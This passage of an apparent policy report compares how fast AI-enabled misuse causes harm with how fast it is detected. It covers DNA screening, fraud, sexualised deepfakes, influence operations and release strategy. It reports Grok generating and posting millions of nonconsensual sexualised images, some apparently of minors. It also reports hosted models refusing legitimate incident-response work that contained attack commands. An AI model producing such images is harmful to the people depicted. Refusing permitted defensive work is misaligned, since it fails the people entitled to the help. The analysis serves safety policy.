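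IFP modelled how the benefit of screening grows with the share of providers that screen. Raising that share from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit climbs quickly above 50–60%, and IFP's goal is more than 80% by 2030. If 80% of providers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, an order sent to a random provider would fail 72% of the time. IFP argues that deterrence adds to this, because a buyer who can't tell which providers screen risks an investigation with every attempt. It therefore advises against publishing lists of the providers that do.

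Most screening was still voluntary in late 2026. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must verify customers, use screening software that a federal standards agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The software providers must also report flagged orders directly to authorities who can act on them, such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

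The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded buyers. A later administration could revise it, and the standards agency's work depends on money it may not get. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

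RAND notes that no law requires screening across the European Economic Area, although the EU has proposed one. Britain has named mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP found at least one such case, a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

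Cost is becoming a weaker objection to checking customers. In a study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

### Esvelt's argument and the doubts about AI

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that society should delay the spread of the ability to cause a pandemic, detect new outbreaks early, and defend people with measures that work against any pathogen. DNA screening is part of delay. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Esvelt welcomed the November policy as a start that would make misuse harder, and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

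Defence is especially important because detection after a release comes late. If cleaner indoor air and protective equipment lengthened the doubling time from three days to six, an outbreak that began with ten infections would reach 254 by day 28 instead of 6,451. Stopping the faster outbreak two weeks earlier would achieve the same reduction, but only if someone had noticed it by then. Building such defences takes years, though. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat.

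The case for urgency depends partly on how much AI helps an attacker, and the newest models do very well on tests of biology knowledge. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and found that it outscored every human expert on the group's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the next model set records on three of four such tests and did well at several computer-based research tasks. By November, Monrad and colleagues thought that AI agents might make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers improved those methods.

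People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle, because laboratory work also takes practice, materials and patience, which a model can't supply by answering exam questions. SecureBio called GPT-5.5's results on practical computer tasks strong but less conclusive than its knowledge scores, and even those tasks involve no physical laboratory work. IFP, which regards the danger as serious, acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but most of that record predates models this capable. Comparing how beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without a model tests this argument more directly than any exam, although a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

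The disagreement affects the delays as well as the number of possible attackers. If the sceptics are right, preparation will stay slow, and providers, suppliers and the police will keep most of their time to notice it. They will have less time if AI removes the practical obstacles too. For the provider with a 10% chance of noticing preparation each week, cutting preparation from 26 weeks to eight would reduce the total chance of detection from 94% to 57%, even with equally good monitoring.

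## Fraud: stopping a payment and recovering the money

A fraudulent payment, unlike an infection, can sometimes be reversed. Whether a bank can recover the money depends on the type of payment and how soon someone notices the fraud. A cardholder can dispute a card payment weeks later. A bank transfer that someone was tricked into sending is usually final, and the fraudster can spread the money across several accounts within minutes, according to Albu, who writes for the payments news site The Paypers. Fraud inside an organisation is much slower. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest Report to the Nations from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the median scheme lasted 12 months.

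### How a card fraud system works

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system like the one their industrial partner runs every day. When someone tries to pay, the system checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is still active. It then applies blocking rules, which refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent. This must happen almost instantly, so the rules are simple. They must also raise very few false alarms, because each one turns away an honest customer.

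After approving a payment, the system compares it with the cardholder's habits and scores it. Investigators write some of the scoring rules by hand, such as one that might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. The riskiest payments trigger alerts, and an investigator calls the cardholder and blocks the card if the payment was fraudulent. The score can therefore help stop later fraud on the card, but not the payment that triggered the alert. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that also use a classifier before approval, which must produce a result within a tenth of a second.

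Because fraud is rare, it is hard to choose the score at which a payment becomes an alert. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system catches 90% of frauds and flags 1% of honest payments by mistake. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about one alert in 12 is real. Catching 99% of the frauds would barely help, since one alert in 11 would then be real. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would make almost half of the alerts real. (Claude's self-assessment, with its 1% false-positive rate, has the same problem.) Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators, who can check only a few alerts a day, may start ignoring them if too many are false.

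Even with these checks, most fraud is detected only after further payments. In the real system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, investigators blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. They blocked most of the others within a week to ten days. But within a day of the first fraud, about 70% of the cards had been used for at least three more payments. Some of those payments were probably the cardholder's own, though fraudsters tend to use a stolen card quickly. The system therefore usually fails to meet the rule D + R < H. Cardholders can tolerate this because they can dispute the payments, which passes the loss to a bank or a shop.

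The later payments can also improve detection. A first payment abroad may look suspicious, but several more in the same country suggest that the cardholder is travelling. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on the payments before and after each suspicious one, and it outperformed a similar classifier that used only the earlier payments.

### Labels that arrive weeks later

To learn from its mistakes, a fraud system needs labels that record whether each payment was fraudulent. Investigators provide some labels quickly, but only for the cards they check. Cardholders provide others more slowly, because they have to read their statements and then complete some paperwork to dispute a payment. If nobody disputes a payment for a set period, perhaps a month, the system labels it genuine, even if it was a fraud that the cardholder never noticed.

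These delays matter most when fraudsters change their methods. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears on 1 March and the classifier gives it a low score. Investigators look only at alerts, so they don't see it. The full set of labels for that day arrives around 31 March. Until then, the only recent labels come from the classifier's own alerts, which show little about the fraud it missed.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed training one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed labels, then combining their estimates. They tested this on more than 75 million payments over three years and found it particularly effective. The method makes better use of the labels but doesn't make cardholders dispute payments sooner, so a low count of confirmed fraud last week may still mean only that they haven't read their statements.

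### Freezing a transfer

Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, according to complaints to the FBI. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion. Card and cheque fraud cost $282 million, although many cardholders probably complain only to their bank.

An American who has sent money to a fraudster can ask the bank to recall it and file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). If the case meets certain criteria, an IC3 team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved (58%), according to Security Point Break (2026), a news site that summarised the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a slightly higher share, 61%, for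 transfers within the United States. If all the other cases involved foreign accounts, the team froze just over half of the money sent abroad.

These totals don't show how quickly the chance of recovery falls, because they combine victims who reported within hours with any who took longer. They are also a poor guide to a typical victim's chances, because the team may not take on cases where the money is already gone. *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that people lost $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud that year, so the frozen $679 million equals less than 4% of the losses.

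Recovery is lower in British data, which cover a broader set of cases. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) found that receiving banks returned 16% of the value of scam claims made after October 2024. The share was 19% for customers of large banks that had belonged to an earlier voluntary refund scheme and 5–6% for customers of small firms. Frontier Economics suggests that larger firms may detect fraud and contact the receiving bank sooner.

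Many victims realise what has happened too late for a freeze to work. In Frontier Economics' data for 2023, victims took more than six months to report 20% of scams by value. Many victims of investment scams take 18 months or more. Romance scams are also slow, and their victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, according to the trade association UK Finance.

In these long scams, someone other than the victim can still prevent much of the loss. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them didn't yet know they were victims, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*. The estimated savings were more than $225 million, or about $60,000 per person contacted. One victim was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement plan.

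Losses from employee fraud also build up gradually. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* cites ACFE figures showing a median loss of $40,000 for schemes caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Earlier detection would probably save less than this gap suggests, because people who keep a fraud going for five years may also have access to more money.

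### Holding suspicious payments

When a bank can't detect a fraud faster, it can slow the payment down. Suppose a fraudster can empty the receiving account ten minutes after a transfer arrives, while the sending bank needs a day to reach its customer and check the reason for the payment. Without a hold, the bank detects the fraud almost a day too late. If it holds the payment for three days, it has two days to spare. The hold increases time to harm without changing time to detection.

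Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing transfer for up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. The bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment justifies asking questions but isn't necessarily suspicious. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, and it can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

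A hold can't help if nothing raises suspicion. Small one-off purchases often look normal, and one British firm told Frontier Economics that prevention in such cases was "almost non-existent". A hold also doesn't help if the victim still trusts the fraudster when it ends. Bank staff sometimes spend hours on the phone with these customers without persuading them. A customer whose bank refuses the payment may send it through another bank.

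Holds also delay honest payments. In the year after October 2024, about 90 in every million transfers on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system, were scams. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of honest transfers, holding every flagged transfer would delay 123 honest ones for each scam caught. At the volume that Frontier Economics' figures imply, almost 3.9 million honest transfers would be delayed each month. Banks therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate before they can use holds widely.

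The number of honest payments that banks delay is unknown. Frontier Economics received no comparable data on holds or false alarms, although firms told it that they were holding more payments and asking more questions. One firm pointed out that delays to business payments can disrupt wages, supplies and property sales. One organisation described a victim with very limited mobility who depended on online banking and suffered when a bank froze her account. But the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful that their bank had intervened.

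### Making banks repay victims

Britain also gave banks a financial reason to stop scams. Since 7 October 2024 they have had to repay most victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can reject a claim if the customer was too careless, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. Repayment moves the loss from the victim to the banks, which can do more to prevent the next scam, but it doesn't recover the money from the fraudster. A model provider lacks this incentive if it doesn't pay for frauds committed with its model.

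In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the new rules.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per million transfers | 122 | 90 |
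| Share of scam losses repaid to victims | 54% | 65% |

The monthly value of scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The PSR (2026) gives a higher repayment rate, 88% over the first 18 months, because it leaves out claims that the rules don't cover.

The new rules probably caused part of the fall, but the evidence is indirect because they applied to every bank at once, leaving no comparison group. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least saw much smaller changes. Stronger incentives would produce this pattern, but firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year. The power to hold payments began in the same month as the duty to repay, and Frontier Economics did not evaluate that power separately, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from holds.

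UK Finance objected that the evaluation underreports slow scams, such as romance and investment fraud. Its figures show the value of scam claims rising by 19% in 2025. They conflict with the evaluation mostly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays, so the 2025 claims can include scams from before October 2024. But UK Finance is right that the evaluation can't show whether slow scams fell, because many victims had not yet reported them.

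Banks' extra costs, including fraud prevention and claims handling, were £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Fraudsters may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Annual losses from scam transfers to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the new rules caused all of that rise, and slow scams fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. These figures exclude the distress victims avoided and the inconvenience to honest customers. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on the gaps in the rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

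### AI-assisted scams and cloned voices

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time, and it received more than 22,000, with losses of over $893 million, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the center and 4% of the losses, so the average loss was roughly twice as high as in other complaints. AI may make scams more profitable, or criminals may use it mostly in investment scams, which already caused large losses. The count is probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether software wrote a message or produced a voice. But some of the victims who mentioned AI would have lost their money even if the criminals hadn't used it.

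ASIS (2026) reports that the FBI warned that lifelike chat and deepfakes make fraud harder to detect, especially when a fraudster panics the victim into acting fast. A parent who hears a child's cloned voice begging for money may pay within minutes. If the bank holds the payment, the parent has time to phone the child. The hold works equally well however realistic the voice is, as long as something about the payment makes the bank suspicious.

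Another defence is a British bank's app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling, so they don't have to judge the voice. The bank told Frontier Economics that this feature, together with new detection rules, had helped cut reports of scams impersonating the bank by more than 70%. The feature doesn't help when a fraudster poses as a relative or the police.

The provider of a hosted model and the victim's bank see different parts of the same scam.

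| Step | What the model provider can see | What the banks can see |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a script or cloning a voice | The request and the answer | Nothing |
| Persuading the victim | Only messages that pass through its model | Nothing, unless the customer describes them |
| Sending the money | Usually nothing | The amount, the recipient and the customer's habits |
| Moving the money on | Usually nothing | Transfers out of the receiving account |
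| Complaining | Only what someone passes on | The customer's claim |

The provider could notice a romance scam weeks before the first payment, but a fraudster's affectionate messages may look like anyone else's. The bank sees the payment, but the customer making it may be behaving normally and using their usual phone.

Combining what the provider and the banks know could reveal scams that neither would recognise alone. For example, a provider that finds a bank account number in a fraudster's script could warn the bank that holds the account. But British banks have trouble sharing such warnings even among themselves. One small firm told Frontier Economics that when it blocks fraudsters, they open accounts elsewhere and come back, a process it called "endless".

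## Which kinds of misuse are detected before the harm is done

The harm from a fake sexual image begins when someone creates or first shares it, which leaves almost no time for detection. A website that deletes the image can't make people unsee it, whereas a bank can sometimes return stolen money. Covert political campaigns usually do their harm more slowly, because they have to find an audience.

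### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025 the social network X let users alter real photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users asked Grok to undress women in the photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results on X.

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The editing feature reaches users | 0 |
| 31 December | An outside company counts about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute | 2 |
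| 3 January 2026 | International news reports describe mass misuse | 5 |
| 5 January | Researchers publish an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images | 7 |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 11 |
| 14 January | X adds technical blocks on undressing people | 16 |

Newswav is the source for the launch date and the two restrictions, and Indicator is the source for the count on 31 December by the detection company Copyleaks. The date when xAI itself recognised the misuse is less clear. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok that admitted "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers know. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that Grok had written an earlier "apology" only because a user asked for one, while the company said nothing for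 days. Outsiders had certainly recognised the problem by 5 January, when AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of the images it studied contained people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Using AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million sexualised images in total, or 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of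 women in nine days. Neither figure is a count of victims, because you can't tell from an image alone whether the person in it is real or agreed to it.

At the Center's average rate, Grok made about 1.4 million sexualised images before 3 January and another 1.6 million before the first restriction on 9 January. Switching the feature off on 3 January would have prevented only the second batch, though that batch would have been larger if the trend started slowly. The restrictions were also incomplete. After 9 January, paying users could still undress people, and the web version of Grok still produced such images for free, according to Futurism. The standalone app reportedly still did so after 14 January, according to Engadget.

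For each victim, a single request created and published the image. Only a refusal or a real-time block could have prevented that harm. Later review could at most have stopped the same user from doing it to someone else.

The US Take It Down Act deals mainly with images that someone has already shared. Its ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, four months after the Grok episode, a platform that receives a valid request has had to remove the image and identical copies within 48 hours (Inside Privacy). The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

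The 48 hours begin when the victim reports the image, not when it is posted (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Suppose an image gets 1,000 views on its first day and half as many on each later day, for an eventual total of 2,000. If the victim discovers and reports it after three days and the platform takes the full 48 hours, 97% of the views will have happened before it is removed. Even with immediate removal, the figure would be 88%. Removal still helps her, since the image can no longer reach an employer years later. But the rule covers only identical copies, so she may have to report it again if someone crops it.

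Minnesota has tried to act earlier by banning the undressing technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns undressing apps but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. A false article that nobody reads does little harm, so time to harm depends on how quickly the operation reaches an audience. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the content is confined to a single community on one platform.

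| Rating | Anthropic's cases | OpenAI's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | Political posts in Kenya | Chinese comments and cartoons about US tariffs |
| Two | Fake news sites run from France; election platform in Malaysia; Iranian opposition in exile | Comments by an Iranian operation |
| Three | Iranian state propaganda; fake news in Bangladesh; campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Fake research institute run from Russia |
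| Four | Russian propaganda on radio in the Central African Republic | Articles by the same Iranian operation |
| Five | None | Russian front organisation in Latin America |

Seven of the eight cases that Anthropic rated had got no further than category three. It did not rate a ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to write material for established channels. Most of OpenAI's earlier cases rated only one or two, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Most of the posts described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that a related Chinese campaign, which blamed data centres for high electricity prices, did not spread beyond its own accounts.

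Detection was not necessarily quick in these cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website dates from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts promoting the institute. The operators may have started using ChatGPT long after the website appeared. Their posts had few views, and their Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Because the audience grew slowly, even slow detection could come before much harm was done.

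OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes operations that got further. The Iranian operators used seven invented names to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Russian operators spread a fake recording during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. A rumour like that could cause panic within hours, and the government had to deny it.

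Fact-checkers and officials recognised some of the Russian fakes months before OpenAI announced its bans. They could correct the stories, but they couldn't close the accounts of operators they hadn't identified. The harm the operation did is uncertain because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

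Both operations relied on audiences that other people had built. OpenAI has seen the same pattern across 30 operations, where those that got into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that engagement probably depended more on how popular the posting accounts were than on the use of AI. The widest authentic reach that Anthropic reported came through state broadcasters.

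Suppose an influence operation starts with 1,000 followers, its audience doubles every four weeks, and serious harm means reaching 100,000 people. The operation would take almost 27 weeks to reach that many. A provider that needs 20 weeks to detect and stop it would do so when the audience is 32,000. If the operator instead gets a story onto a radio station with 100,000 listeners, serious harm begins with the first broadcast.

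An election further shortens the time available for detection, because a correction published after the vote can't change anyone's ballot. Anthropic removed the Kenyan operator well before the 2027 election, but it banned the accounts behind the Russian state-media articles on Moldova months after that country had voted. An operation that starts shortly before a vote has little time to build its own audience, so the most dangerous late operations are those that use an audience someone else has built.

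The ratings measure how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion at all. If they rarely do, serious harm either comes later than the ratings indicate or does not occur.

### The kinds compared

The table below splits a kind of misuse into parts where the verdicts differ. Outside detection times start at the break-in for intrusions and at the first fraudulent payment for card fraud. Times in the provider's column start at the first misuse of its model. That column has the weakest evidence because providers publish few dates.

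| Kind of misuse | Time to serious harm | Detection by the provider | Detection by others | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Seconds | At once if a filter works | Within a week for Grok | No, but removal limits it | Strong on speed, from one large episode | Harm usually first |
| Theft of data | Sometimes hours after the break-in | No figure; one stolen key worked for three weeks | Median of 14 days for all intrusions | No | Fair: Mandiant's cases | Harm usually first |
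| Ransomware | When attackers lock systems or destroy backups | No figure | Often when the attackers announce themselves | Partly, from backups | Fair: Mandiant's cases | Depends on finding the intruder during preparation |
| Espionage | When the spy copies the first important secret | No figure | Median of 122 days | No, but later secrets may be safe | Fair: Mandiant's cases | Harm usually first |
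| Mass break-ins through a software flaw | About four hours from the first preparations | None if the attacker runs the model | No figure for each victim | Partly | Weak: one detailed timeline | Harm usually first |
| Biological attack: preparation | Probably weeks or months | No figure, but repeated chances | When a DNA supplier or the police notice | Not needed if someone stops it | Weak: few relevant cases | Depends on slow preparation that someone can see |
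| Biological attack: outbreak | About three weeks after release in the earlier example | Cannot see it | Median of 20 days for natural outbreaks | No | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for attacks | Harm usually first |
| Card fraud | First payment | Rarely sees it | 30% of cards blocked within a day | Usually, for the cardholder | Strong, from one payment system | Harm usually first |
| Urgent bank transfers | Minutes | May see the script | Often after the money has gone | Sometimes | Fair | Depends on the bank holding the payment |
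| Romance and investment scams | Often weeks, then more with each payment | May see the messages | Often months | Rarely | Fair | Depends on someone other than the victim noticing |
| Surveillance | First use against real people | One platform stopped as a pilot | No figure | No | Weak: a few cases | Depends on catching it during testing |
| Influence operation building its own audience | Months | Often months | Varies | Partly, by correction | Fair on reach, weak on persuasion | Detection usually first |
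| Influence operation with a borrowed audience, or just before a vote | Hours or days | Weeks to months | Sometimes days for a fake, longer for its source | Not after the vote | Weak: a few cases | Harm usually first |

Detection usually comes before harm in only one row of the table. In the five conditional rows, the misuser has to do something that someone else could notice before serious harm begins, such as win a victim's trust or grow a pathogen. The surveillance verdict is based mainly on the one platform that Anthropic stopped early. In another case, a user aligned with the Chinese government had used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghurs in Syria before being detected.

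The verdicts ignore severity. Harm usually comes first in card fraud and in outbreaks, but a bank can refund the cardholder.

### One model with many misuses

A general model that writes friendly messages may also find software flaws and answer questions about viruses. The developer therefore can't make a separate release decision for each kind of misuse in the table, and has to use the conclusions about several of them to set the release terms for one product.

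An average across kinds of misuse is misleading. In an invented example, a model attracts 1,000 attempts at misuse a month. Each successful fraud costs $10,000 and each successful cyberattack $100,000, while the one biological attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage.

| Kind | Attempts | Share stopped in time | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 90% | $0.9 million |
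| Cyberattack | 99 | 50% | $5 million |
| Biological attack | 1 | 0% | $100 million |

The provider stops 86% of all attempts in time, but the single biological attempt accounts for 94% of the expected damage. Better fraud detection would therefore raise the share of attempts stopped but barely change the total expected damage. If a separate safeguard blocked 90% of biological attempts, their expected damage would be $10 million, still the largest of any category. If it blocked 99%, that figure would fall to $1 million, and cyberattacks would become the main reason for caution.

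The worst-placed severe kind should therefore set the terms for the whole model when four conditions hold:

- a single success would do more damage than the developer is willing to accept;
- harm usually comes before detection and response;
- the model adds substantially to what substitutes already offer;
- no separate safeguard reliably stops that kind.

Some kinds of attack could plausibly meet the first condition. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) says that developers, in their reports, and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern.

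If the fourth condition fails because a separate safeguard does work, the developer can judge the remaining kinds of misuse by their own delays. How well such a safeguard works depends on whether the misuse looks different from honest use. A request to undress someone in a photograph is fairly easy to recognise, and X could restrict image editing without closing the rest of Grok. Biology is harder, as Anthropic found when its filters reacted to a basic question about protein. Influence operations are close to impossible to separate from honest use by subject. The Kenyan operator used the same workflow to promote politicians and shops, and the Russians behind the Latin American campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop ordinary office work. But an operation that has to build its own audience usually leaves time for later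 review.

A separate safeguard also has to cover every way of reaching the model. For example, X's restrictions left gaps in Grok's website and app. With open weights, the developer can't enforce a filter on other people's computers, so a kind of misuse that only a filter could stop again affects the whole release. Safeguards can also fail together. If a model relies on its own refusals for both biology and cyberattacks, a way of disguising harmful requests that works for one may work for the other. Independent classifiers are less likely to share a weakness.

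One objection to basing the release terms on the worst-placed kind of misuse is that the least certain estimate may then determine the whole decision. The evidence on biological preparation is among the weakest in the table, whereas honest users would certainly lose something if the developer withheld the model. If the chance of $100 billion of damage were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the biological attempt in the example would account for $1 million of expected damage, less than the cyberattacks. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell the two cases apart. This uncertainty is a reason to fund a separate biological safeguard, which would be useful in either case and would restrict far fewer people than withholding the model.

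The kind of misuse least likely to be detected before it does harm can also change after release. Grok was already public when X added photo editing in December 2025, and within days sexual images had become its most urgent misuse. A developer therefore needs to compare time to detection with time to harm again for each major new feature, as well as for each new model.

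## Choosing who gets access, and when

If detection usually comes before serious harm, a developer can offer a hosted model to the public and correct mistakes as its reviews uncover them. If harm usually comes first, the developer has to act before a misuser gets an answer, either by blocking harmful requests in real time or by limiting access to people it has vetted. Releasing open weights makes sense only if the developer can accept never being able to recall the model.

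### Matching access to the kind of misuse

| Situation | Example | Access that fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection usually comes first | Influence operation building its own audience | Hosted public access with later review | The operator borrows an audience |
| Harm usually comes first, and requests look harmful | Undressing someone in a photograph | Hosted public access with real-time blocking | The filter misses one app or website |
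| Harm usually comes first, and requests look like honest work | Finding a software flaw | Vetted users, starting with defenders | Someone steals or shares a login |
| The misuser must first take a slow step that others can see | Growing a pathogen | Hosted access with strict blocking, plus checks by DNA suppliers | A supplier doesn't check |
| Harm would be tolerable even if the provider never noticed it | Spam from a small model | Open weights | The model proves more dangerous than expected |

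A general model may need several of these approaches at once. Its developer could offer a chatbot to everyone, block requests to undress people in images, and reserve the strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. Some harm that comes before detection, such as card fraud that a bank refunds, doesn't require restricting the model.

Blocking works badly when defenders and attackers send the same material. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026. Staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

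A provider could avoid such refusals by vetting emergency responders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already does something similar for security professionals. Vetting takes time, though, so a company that applies during an attack may get access too late.

### Why defenders might go first

Hacking is the clearest case for vetting users, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether the person plans to repair it or exploit it. A defender-first window gives the people who will repair flaws access before everyone else. Three papers from 2026 use mathematical models to work out when this helps.

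*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over a software flaw. The attacker has to either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success. A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average.

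The following averages for one flaw are the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. They do not account for the possibility that an attacker works from the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
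| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender three, so the attacker's lead doubles. If only the defender has it, the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready. Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, however good the model is. Defenders therefore benefit mainly from having a better model than the attacker.

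In the full model, with two flaws, the best defender-first window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates for one flaw, some defender-first window beat both immediate release and withholding the AI model in 80% to 95% of runs.

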